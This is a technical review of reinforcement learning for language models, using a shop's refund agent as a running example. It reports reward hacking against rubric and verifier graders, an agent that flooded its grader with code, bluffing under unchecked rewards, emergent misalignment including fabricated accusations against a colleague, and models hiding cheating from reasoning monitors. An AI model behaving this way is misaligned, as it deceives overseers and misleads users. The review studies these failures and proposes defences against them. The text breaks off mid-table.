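Training with a stronger grader did not make the model better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of judges to compare the medical model trained under the strong grader with the original. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

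On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The likely cause is what the criteria rewarded. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The evidence for this cause is correlational, since nobody retrained the model with rebalanced criteria.

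This also weakens the HealthBench result, because 76% of HealthBench's weight goes to criteria of the same kind, which reward inclusion. The steady rise in scores under the strong grader may therefore partly reflect longer answers. The fall under the weak grader is harder to dismiss, because scores fell even on a benchmark that rewards inclusion.

### How soon a model finds a bias

A grader's natural errors are hard to study because nobody has a complete list of them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known errors to the grading instead. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. Since they knew the score without the bonus, they could identify the training step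 at which the scores with and without it diverged and the feature became common among high-scoring answers.

Six of the eight runs developed reward hacking. The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

| Training questions | Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
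|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct (following instructions) | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Features that often accompanied good work became common early, probably because training reinforced them along with the work. There were only six runs, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. For the shop, this suggests that extra credit for something good replies already contain, such as a polite closing line, is a more urgent problem than extra credit for something bizarre.

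A late start didn't reduce the damage. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader did less harm, and the model kept most of its gain. The planted bonus is large and perfectly consistent, so it shows how a model responds to a dependable error, but natural errors may be weaker.

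### Passing a check without learning the rule

Programs that check answers can also reward the wrong thing. Many teams train on verifiable rewards, which come from checking the model's output against a known answer, a test or a rule. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies puzzles in which a model sees several trains, some heading east and some west, and has to write a rule that explains the difference. A good answer would be "a train heads east if it has a red car".

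The usual check tests whether the model's rule labels each train in the puzzle correctly. An answer that just lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it contains no rule. Some models made the list look like a rule by referring to cars that only the eastbound trains had.

Helff and colleagues detected these answers by renaming the trains and cars and rerunning the same answers. "Has a red car" still works after the renaming, but "train0 heads east" fails because no train is called train0 anymore.

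They then trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one with the ordinary check and one with the renamed check. For the copy trained with the ordinary check, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, only the score on the ordinary check kept rising, and by step 500 the gap between the two scores was about 3.5 points out of 10. For the copy trained with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero.

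This is good evidence that the check caused the shortcut, although it comes from one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle. The comparison between released models is weaker evidence. GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 368 of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 on 4, and GPT-4o on none. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to training on verifiable rewards, but they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two Olmo 3 models with that training took no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1, which had more of it, took 13.

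### An agent that overwhelmed its grader

Shortcuts can also appear when a grader combines exact checks with a model's judgement. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta in which agents use simulated phone apps. The grader checks every action that changes something against a reference, requiring an exact match for fields such as an email's ID and using a language model to judge free text.

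When the researchers trained an agent on this grader's scores, the agent found a weakness in the search tasks, which require only one such action, a message to the user with the answer. The agent began filling the message with increasingly complicated code. In the published example, the user asks which contact appears in the most calendar events, and the reply is mostly nested template commands that contain no one's name. The code overwhelmed the model grader, which passed the message.

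Froger and colleagues added the same check on message style to every task. In follow-up experiments, this check stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking.

The benchmark's grader has a precision of 99% on 450 hand-labelled runs, far better than most model graders. However, those runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, so the figure doesn't show how well the grader would resist exploitation by an agent trained on its scores. Before training starts, a team can test this with little effort by giving its grader answers that should fail, such as a page of irrelevant code, an empty reply or a copy of the rubric.

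### Paying for an answer that nobody checks

Some rewards contain an exploitable option by design. Suppose the shop gives its agent 1 point for a correct decision, 0 for a wrong one and 0.8 for passing the case to a person. If the agent decides correctly 70% of the time, it earns an average of 0.7 by deciding, which is less than the 0.8 it gets for passing the case on. Training will push the agent towards passing on every case, including those it could have handled.

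Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a general version of this comparison. Their main coding example asks whether a program has a bug. If the model answers "buggy", it has to supply an input that makes the program fail, and a checker can confirm it. If it answers "correct", it gets paid without any check, even on a buggy program. Their baseline rule is that honest answers survive training when

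success rate × pay for a confirmed answer > pay for the unchecked answer

One coding model found a valid failing input 73.5% of the time it tried, so the reward for a confirmed answer must be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. Across seven conditions, which included logic problems and school mathematics, no run above this threshold ended with the model almost always bluffing. Some runs just below it also avoided this outcome, because the model became better at finding valid answers before bluffing became dominant.

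A much larger reward for the confirmed answer causes the opposite error. When the reward was three times the threshold, two coding models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. On a logic task, it helped to start with a high reward and lower it once the model's success rate had risen. The shop could apply the rule before training by measuring how often its agent decides correctly and setting the reward for a referral below that rate.

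### What the training record cannot reveal

The measured score rises in all these cases, which raises the question of whether a closer analysis of the training data could expose the problem. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that in general it can't. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

Let p be the share of answers that the grader passes and q the share of those passes that are bad. The share of answers that are both good and passed is then

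p × (1 − q)

In the refund example, p rose from 0.69 to 0.78 while q rose from 0.087 to 0.192, and the product stayed at 0.63. If q had risen any faster, the score would have gone up while the number of good passes went down. Moya and colleagues derive how quickly the odds of a bad pass grow under idealized training:

growth = p × (1 − p) × (leakage + q × D²)

D measures the difference between the weight changes that make bad passes more likely and those that make good passes more likely. The term q × D² is never negative and grows with q, so bad passes tend to reinforce themselves. Leakage is positive if the changes that favour good answers over rejected ones favour bad passes even more. For example, practice at writing clear confirmations helps the refund agent's honest replies, but it may help its false promises more. Leakage can also be negative, which limits bad passes.

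The effect of training therefore depends on what share of the passes are bad at the start. In one simulation, when that share was 10%, both the score and the true success rate improved. At 30%, the true success rate improved at first and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout.

The record can't show whether the grader has passed bad replies. Suppose two shops have the same agent, grader and training data, but all the replies the grader passes are good in one shop and some are bad in the other. The grader gives the same scores in both, so the logs, the model's weights and the updates are identical. Analyzing them can't distinguish the two shops, so no automatic adjustment based on them can be guaranteed to remove the bad passes and keep the good ones.

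Audits distinguish good passes from bad ones, which the grader scores the same. An audit here is a trustworthy label on an answer that the grader passed. Moya and colleagues use these labels to make the audited bad passes less likely. They restrict the adjustment so that it doesn't slow the growth in the overall pass rate, which means that good passes must replace any bad ones it removes.

In one experiment, a small language model had to replace digits in a sequence. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the others wrong. After ordinary training, the grader passed 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every passed answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

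Real tasks will be harder than the test, which had one simple exploit and labels that were always right. A quarter of the audits was enough to reveal the exploit. The theory also assumes that the grader never rejects a good answer. A customer of a hosted training service usually controls the grader but not the update, so the customer would have to use audits to repair the grader between training runs.

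The shop could detect the change in the refund example with a small audit. If it labeled 100 passed replies from before training and 100 from after, it would expect to find about 9 bad replies in the first set and 19 in the second. It would have roughly a 60% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 replies in each set, the chance would be nearly 90%.

### Whether reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

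An agent that learns to make false promises of refunds may also start to misbehave in other situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, although nobody had trained them to.

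Later experiments on open models have reproduced the cheating more reliably than its spread to other misaligned behaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families at the UK AI Security Institute. When the prompt described the available hacks, all the models learned to use them at most training settings. The highest average rate of misaligned behaviour in those runs was 6.4%. The average reached 12.8% in an Olmo model that had learned about the hacks from synthetic documents rather than the prompt. Most of that came from one test, in which the model could advance its own interests by inventing a compliance violation by a human colleague, and did so 65% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, showed little increase.

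Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B, which they trained on coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Only the runs that learned to cheat became more misaligned. Telling the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, kept misalignment about as low as in models that never cheated. The UK researchers had found no measurable benefit from this method. Documents that presented cheating as acceptable made the model describe cheating favourably, but it became more misaligned after training than it did without them.

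Inoculation prompting addresses only the spread, and the model still cheats. In all three studies, the researchers told the models about the hacks through prompts or documents, so the results may not apply to a refund agent that drifts into using a phrase that the grader rewards. Because the studies disagree, the shop could test for wider changes directly by checking after training whether its agent has started to misreport other things, such as delivery dates or stock.

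### When training hides the shortcut

Penalizing a model for writing statements like "I'll just hard-code the answer" in its reasoning may not stop it from cheating. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalized a model for reasoning about cheating on coding tasks. Under strong pressure, the model learned to keep cheating without revealing it in its reasoning.

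A team that monitored only the reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement, so Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong optimization pressure on written reasoning. The penalty is also a grader, and the model can satisfy it by leaving something out of its reasoning.

Models can leave a shortcut out of their written reasoning even without such a penalty. Golechha and colleagues saw Olmo 32B work on an honest solution in its reasoning and then submit a hack. This happened more often when training strongly penalized the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Written reasoning is therefore useful for finding shortcuts, but reasoning that mentions no shortcut is weak evidence that there are none.

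### Defences

Training with a stronger grader is the remedy with the best experimental support. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, it cut the number of wrong credits to about a seventh and roughly halved the decline in overall quality. Training calls the grader for every answer, and GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, so many teams choose the cheaper one, but the saving is wasted if the model stops improving at step 200.

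The rubric also needs penalties for false claims, irrelevant material and unnecessary length, because better grading can't make up for missing criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random criteria during training, which makes a fixed list harder to exploit. This may help with the criteria on the list, but it can't penalize faults that are missing from the list.

An independent grader shows whether the gains are real. In *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger model from a different family grades the same answers as the training grader every 20 steps. A growing gap between the two scores is the warning sign, because a constant gap may only mean that one grader is stricter.

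This works only if the graders have different weaknesses. If both give long answers higher scores, both scores will rise as the answers get longer, and the gap will stay the same. Wang and colleagues may have seen this. When they trained a model on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus, it fell almost ten points behind the normally trained model on instruction following, but scored two points higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers. They suspect that Arena-Hard's grader rewarded the same features. The independent grader should therefore sometimes grade without the rubric, and people should check some of its verdicts.

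Altered test cases are the most convincing defence where the right answer is known. The shop can change the order numbers, names and prices in a case and recalculate the correct refund. It can also make the payment system return an error, so that "your refund is on its way" becomes false. An agent that has learned the phrase instead of the task will fail these variants. Training on them with a grader that checks the payment records also removes the reward for the phrase. The method is less useful for open-ended writing, where it is hard to design a change that affects only the shortcut.

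Early stopping limits the damage from a grader that the team can't improve. The team can't use the training score to choose when to stop, because in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs it was highest at or near the end even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. For the same reason, a platform that keeps only the versions with the highest training scores may discard the best one. The team should save versions throughout training and use the independent grader to choose between them.

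Where a panel is too expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest using a signal from the model itself. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collect its answers, and compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The two probabilities should converge as training succeeds. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It can't provide the guarantee that Moya and colleagues rule out. It also requires access to the model's probabilities and depends on the model understanding the rubric well enough to follow it.

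Another option is to have an agent read the training outputs. Wang and colleagues' detector compares answers from early and late in training, proposes a shortcut the model may have learned, and searches for the step where it became common. It found all six cases of hacking, and its estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six. Each run had only one planted bias, but real training may involve several at once.

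Stopping early still gives up the improvement a better grader would have allowed. The medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench, while the one trained with the strong grader reached 0.316. If hacking starts at step 68, as it did with the blessings, stopping before then may preserve little improvement.

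## Whether trained models solve new problems or only answer more consistently

Suppose training raises the refund agent's score from 40% to 72%, and an independent grader confirms the gain. The agent may have learned to handle cases it couldn't handle before, or it may now be right nearly every time on cases it used to get right half the time. Researchers have argued since 2025 about which of these effects training with verifiable rewards has. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

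### The test with many tries

The argument centres on an experiment by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models up to 1,024 tries at each problem, before and after training, and counted a problem as solved if any try was correct. The share of problems solved this way, which is pass@k with a very large k, is the model's coverage.

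A single try measures how often a model succeeds, while hundreds of tries come closer to measuring whether it can succeed at all. As both models get more tries, the untrained model should catch up with the trained one if training only makes existing solutions more likely, but stay behind if training teaches new solutions.

Accuracy and coverage can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the shop has 80 ordinary cases and 20 awkward ones:

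| Agent | Success rate, ordinary cases | Success rate, awkward cases | Right on one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 2% | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 72% | 80% |

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems:

| Training steps | Right on one try | Solved within 256 tries |
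|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss at step 150 is only about seven problems, and three of the six training algorithms compared ended slightly above the untrained model's 69.1%. The loss of about 43 problems by step 450 is harder to dismiss. For this model, coverage barely changed at first and shrank as training went on. With a 32-billion-parameter model on another benchmark, the untrained version scored about nine points higher than the trained one at 128 tries.

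A model given 256 tries could reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the written solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems with the untrained model and 23 of 25 with the trained one. The untrained model also overtook the trained one on programming tasks, where a wrong program rarely passes every test by luck.

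### Which problems a model loses

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, July 2026) explains the loss by sorting problems according to how often the untrained model solves them.

| Class | Success rate per try before training | Expected effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved-easy | Above 60% | Safe to reinforce |
| Reachable | 10% to 60% | Usually safe to reinforce |
| Boundary | About 0.2% to 10% | Rare correct solutions may disappear |
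| Out of reach | Below about 0.2% | Little to lose |

The lower limit of the boundary class is a 40% chance of at least one success in 256 tries, or roughly one success per 500 tries.

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of GRPO's groups of eight answers provide no training signal because all eight are wrong. Updates from easier problems change the same weights and can make correct solutions to the hard problem even rarer.

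Zhou reports that GRPO reduced coverage of boundary problems by 39 points. A modified method, which holds the model close to its original behaviour on problems it failed in all eight attempts, cut the number of boundary problems lost from 654 to 91. These figures need caution because Zhou counts 654 lost boundary problems but only 201 lost problems across all four classes, including boundary problems, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The main results for the untrained model and for GRPO also match Yue and colleagues' to the decimal, although Zhou presents the GRPO results as averages of three new runs. The mechanism is plausible, but these discrepancies make the paper weak as independent confirmation.

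Yuan, Chen and colleagues (June 2026) provide better evidence in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems and tested it on 976 others. The untrained model had solved 711 of these within 256 tries. After training, the model failed 152 of the 711 and solved 38 of the other 265. The untrained model had solved 120 of the 152 lost problems fewer than five times in 256, which fits Zhou's account. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that losses and gains were closer to equal. After GRPO training, the model failed 6.3% of the problems the original model could solve and newly solved 5.4%.

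Much of the loss in coverage came late in training, when accuracy barely improved. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average one-try accuracy on two of the harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A team that stops training when its validation score levels off would avoid most of this loss and save money.

### Evidence that training adds solutions

Yuan and colleagues nevertheless argue that training teaches new solutions, and that the losses hide them. If the model solves a problem once in eight tries, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more practice on that problem can't improve coverage. They therefore trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight tries. Coverage rose above the untrained model's on both benchmarks they report for this test.

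GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, so Yuan and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1. This makes those answers less likely and leaves more probability for others, including any correct ones.

The final method also uses some problems that the model solved in up to three of eight attempts. On AIME 2025, it raised coverage from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On two larger benchmarks, coverage barely changed, while one-try accuracy rose by 9 and 13 points. The clearest result is therefore a large gain in accuracy without the usual loss of coverage. These results come from one run of each method.

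Coverage also rose in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), a November study of a much smaller model, OLMo-2-1B. Over training, the model's one-try accuracy on grade-school arithmetic rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its coverage at 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. But the coverage test used 128 problems, so the gain is three problems. The comparison also starts after 200 steps of training, so any earlier loss of coverage would not appear. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training only made the model more likely to use its best existing solutions. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), ordinary GRPO raised a small Qwen model's coverage from 57.8% to 60.0%, a gain of two problems out of 90.

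Whether reinforcement learning helps a model solve new problems seems to depend on its earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared two ways of training the same partly trained models. When the models were first trained on worked solutions to the questions, reinforcement learning improved one-try accuracy but not coverage. Without that step, it improved one-try accuracy and also coverage, at least up to 32 tries. The paper's suggested explanation is that models which have already seen the solutions have less left to discover.

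The largest gains came when training included solutions written by a stronger model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave each model 256 tries per problem to find the limit of its ability. They then trained it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, followed by ordinary GRPO. After three rounds, coverage at 256 tries had risen by an average of 9.8 points across five models. GRPO without the written solutions lowered it by 0.5 points.

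A grader can only reward solutions that the model produces, whereas a teacher can supply others. If the refund agent never correctly handles a payment split between a card and a voucher, a few examples written by staff will probably help more than another thousand graded failures.

### Newly solved, or made likelier

A model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails 256 times in a row. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 tries on average, it has a 0.999²⁵⁶, or 77%, chance of failing all 256. If training raises the success rate to 1 in 100, the chance of at least one success in 256 tries becomes 92%. An experimenter would probably record this as a new ability, although training had only made the model ten times more likely to solve a problem it could already solve. The experimenter would need about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the untrained model solve it.

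Counts of newly solved problems are also flawed because they include only problems the untrained model failed, some of which it might solve if tested again. Yuan and colleagues' untrained model missed 265 problems. If its success rate on each was 1 in 1,000, it would have "newly solved" about 60 on a retest without any training, compared with the 70 they counted after two passes of training.

Yuan and colleagues check for this. If a problem's success rate never changed, a single success would be as likely to fall in the earlier batch of 256 tries as in the later one, so it isn't evidence of improvement. Five successes would all fall in the later batch only 3% of the time. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 27 had at least two successes and only three had at least five. With hundreds of problems in the test, those three could have occurred by chance. The losses are much harder to attribute to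 chance, since 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five successes before training.

The other studies mostly report total coverage. Selection doesn't inflate this total, because random gains and losses tend to cancel, but an increase could still come from either new solutions or existing ones becoming more likely. Zhou avoids part of this difficulty by using one set of tries to sort the problems and another to measure coverage.

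More tries would narrow the question but not settle it. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to a vast range of texts, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, points out that standard training can't reach outputs whose starting probability is exactly zero. In that strict sense, training never creates anything new. But a solution that goes from one try in a billion to one in ten is new for practical purposes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that training can teach behaviours nearly absent from the original model if the reward is accurate and gives enough guidance along the way. The disagreement is about how often ordinary training does this, and so far it has not done so often on mathematics with pass/fail rewards.

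### When consistency is enough

The agent gets one attempt to help a customer with a cracked kettle. In the example above, the trained agent handles 72 of 100 customers correctly, and the untrained agent handles 40. The untrained agent gets nearly every case right at least once in 256 attempts, but that helps only if the shop can generate all those attempts and pick out a correct one before any money is transferred.

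Even products that allow several tries rarely allow hundreds. Verma compared Qwen3-14B before and after training, in a test that cost about three dollars. The trained model led by 2.1 points on one try and by about 4.8 points at 4 to 16 tries, but the untrained model had overtaken it by 64 tries. A coding agent that writes 10 fixes and keeps one that passes the tests would therefore do better with the trained model.

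Lost coverage matters more to a team that runs large searches or plans to train again, because further training can't reinforce correct answers the model never produces. It also matters if the model had a fair chance of solving the awkward cases before training. A fall from 2% to 0% would make little difference to those customers, but a fall from 30% to 5% would be a serious loss that an overall rise could hide. Comparing results case by case, with the same number of runs before and after training, would reveal it.

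The coverage test is useless for tasks with only a few possible answers. If the agent only has to answer "refund" or "refuse", a model that guesses at random will get nearly every case right at least once within a few tries.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A rise in accuracy may also have little to do with what the grader rewarded. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained models with rewards that were random or favoured wrong answers, and one family of models still scored higher on mathematics benchmarks. A higher score therefore doesn't by itself prove that a model learned from correct grades.

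*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* attributes the effect to narrow training data. When all the prompts are of one kind and the model already gives the correct answer a high probability, training can improve performance on that kind of problem even with a poor reward. When the model was trained with random rewards on a broad mix of prompts, its outputs became more random and its abilities got worse.

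Answer format may also be part of the explanation. Mathematics checkers often look for the final answer in a box, so a model's score can rise when it learns where to put answers it could already produce. When Yuan and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box, the untrained model's scores rose on every benchmark. They interpret some of the gains from short training as better instruction following. The two explanations are compatible, and neither implies that random grades teach reasoning.

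The shop could test for such effects by training a second copy of its agent on the same cases with the grades shuffled, although this doubles the cost of training. If both copies improve equally, the improvement didn't come from the content of the grades.

### Agents that use tools

More attempts can't always make up for too few steps in each attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to search for the film, read the director's name and then search for that person. An agent limited to one search per attempt would have to know or guess the nationality, however many times it tried. Training might therefore do more for agents than for models that only write solutions.

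Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a Qwen2.5-7B model and a search tool. They trained one copy with GRPO on 200 questions and another by imitation, using worked examples for the same questions. Each copy then had 64 tries at 100 questions of each type, with up to five rounds of searching where the tool was available:

| Test questions | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO | Gained and lost with GRPO |
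|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do on dependent searches, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. If training had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur about 22% of the time. In the mathematics row, three problems changed in each direction although the training contained no mathematics, which gives a sense of how much the results vary by chance. A question with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 also has a 94% chance of going unsolved in 64 tries, so the agent may already have been able to solve some of the five newly solved questions before training, but only rarely.

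The comparison with imitation is more convincing. On dependent searches, the GRPO copy solved nine questions that the imitation copy missed, and the reverse happened on only one. The imitation copy's searches had also become much less varied, with about 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 40 for the untrained model and 46 for the GRPO copy.

GRPO slightly lowered single-try accuracy on dependent searches, from 36.3% to 33.5%. Training this agent would not have helped a product where each customer gets one attempt.

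### Transfer to new tasks and tools

The mathematics row is also a small test of whether training on search transfers to mathematics. It shows no transfer, since the number of solved problems stayed at 84. The survey on scaling reasoning models similarly reports that reasoning learned from verifiable rewards helps much less with general questions than with checkable ones.

*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test. An access policy allows or blocks an agent's request, such as sending a file to an outside website. A second model, which can't see the policy, has to name a set of facts that forced the decision, with no unnecessary facts. It has 30 turns to test altered requests or check whether a set of facts is sufficient. A program has every correct answer, so the grader makes no errors.

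Even so, reinforcement learning did little to improve a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 83% (five more correct answers) on the 24 requests used to monitor training, but only from 53% to 56% (two more) on 64 separate requests under the same policy. In a second run, from another starting copy, accuracy fell to 6%. The successful run did change the model's method considerably. The model had stopped testing altered requests and spent all 30 turns on sufficiency checks.

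Arunkumar and colleagues tested transfer to unfamiliar policies with copies trained by imitation, not reinforcement learning. The best copy was trained on 2,000 examples of an algorithm that removes unnecessary facts one at a time. It was right 92% of the time on the policy it had trained on and 48% on three new ones. Its answers on the new policies were still sufficient 94% of the time, but they often included facts that didn't matter. The copies trained on this algorithm had learned a routine for ten facts and still made ten checks when a policy had only three. Claude Haiku 4.5, with no special training and one extra sentence of instruction, was right on all 47 requests under the new policies.

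Neither study trained an agent by reinforcement learning on one set of tools and tested it on another, so the size of that effect is still unknown. The imitation results are a reason not to assume that skills will transfer. If the shop trains its agent on `look_up_order` and `issue_refund`, it should hold back some test cases with renamed tools, different field names and a changed refund period. It should also run the untrained model on those cases, since with a good prompt it may adapt better than the trained one.

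### From small mathematics models to hosted agents

Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, exact answer checks and modest amounts of training. But the mechanism should also apply to hosted services that use GRPO, such as Amazon's. A model trained on such a service learns as little from a group of eight failed attempts as a small Qwen model does, and long training on cases it already handles can still make it less likely to produce rare solutions.

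The percentages are much less likely to apply to hosted models. These models have usually had extensive training already, and the results from partly trained models suggest that a further short round would mainly make them more consistent. The same may be true of larger models. *LUMOS* (2026) found that reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation narrowed substantially between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and suggests that for larger models the advantage is mostly finding good answers in fewer tries. Agents' tasks are also harder to grade than sums, so grading errors are a further problem, besides any loss of coverage.

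These findings don't set a limit on reinforcement learning in general. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would overcome the limit they found, and they proposed training on many-step interactions as one possible way to do so. According to the survey, one project with prolonged training kept extending what its model could solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, while progress on others levelled off. A shop training an agent on a few hundred refund cases is working at a far smaller scale than that project or a leading laboratory training its own models. It is safer for the shop to plan for a more consistent agent and to treat any new ability as unproven until it is tested on held-back cases.

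## Whether the written reasoning becomes correct and is used

A coverage test counts a problem as solved if any of the model's answers is right, however the model reached it. An agent can therefore become more accurate while the reasoning it writes stays wrong or has no effect on what it does. Researchers have tested written reasoning for three properties:

- It is **correct** if every step is true and follows from what came before.
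- It is **used** if the model's answer depends on it.
- It is **sufficient** if a reader who sees only the reasoning can work out the answer.

Reasoning can have some of these properties and lack others. When the refund agent counts 15 days since the kettle's delivery instead of 12, one step is wrong, but the reasoning is still sufficient because it leads a reader to the right decision. If the agent had decided on the refund before it wrote anything, its reasoning would be unused, even if every step were correct. If it writes only "I checked the policy and it applies", that may be true, but it is insufficient because nobody could work out the amount from it.

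### Counting only sound solutions

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, studied whether training makes the steps more correct. They argue that ordinary coverage flatters untrained models, which often reach a right answer through bad reasoning when they have hundreds of tries. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a try as a success only if the answer and the reasoning are both right. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", a common name for written reasoning.) If D of G tries meet both conditions:

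CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

CoT-Pass@k uses the usual pass@k formula but counts a run as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. Suppose the refund agent handles the kettle case correctly in four of six runs, but only one of those four contains sound reasoning. Its pass@3 is 100%, and its CoT-Pass@3 is 1 − 10/20, or 50%.

Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on verifiable rewards. The base model caught up on ordinary coverage as the number of tries grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained version stayed ahead at every number of tries up to 1,024 on two years of the AIME mathematics competition. The 2025 results are better evidence because that year's problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

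The advantage was much smaller on two easier benchmarks, where the untrained model needed only a few tries, and did not appear on a benchmark with many physics problems. The clear result therefore comes from about 60 competition problems and one pair of models.

The researchers also ran the training themselves, for more than two weeks on 32 processors. The share of correct answers that also had correct reasoning began to rise within the first few steps and continued to rise slowly and steadily throughout training, on both easy and hard questions. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. GRPO gets no training signal from groups in which every answer is right, so further progress had to come from groups that still contained a wrong one.

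### Why rewarding answers can improve the steps

Wen and colleagues' explanation rests on an assumption they call logical coherence, that correct reasoning leads to a right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Let α be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, β the chance after flawed reasoning, and p the share of solutions with correct reasoning. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are:

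correct reasoning: (1 − p) × (α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p × (α − β) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is larger than β, training favours correct reasoning on average, even though the grader reads only the answers.

How strongly training favors correct reasoning depends on the test cases. Suppose half of the refund agent's solutions contain correct reasoning, which always leads to the right decision. If flawed reasoning leads to the right decision only 20% of the time, correct reasoning gets an average advantage of +0.82. But if most orders are far from the 30-day limit, miscounting the days rarely changes the decision. Flawed reasoning might then lead to the right decision 90% of the time, and the advantage would fall to +0.23. Adding cases at 29 and 31 days would strengthen the incentive to count correctly.

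The averages can also hide a flaw that training reinforces. Suppose some solutions use a shortcut that happens to fit every training case, such as approving any request that mentions damage:

| Reasoning | Share of solutions | Right answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
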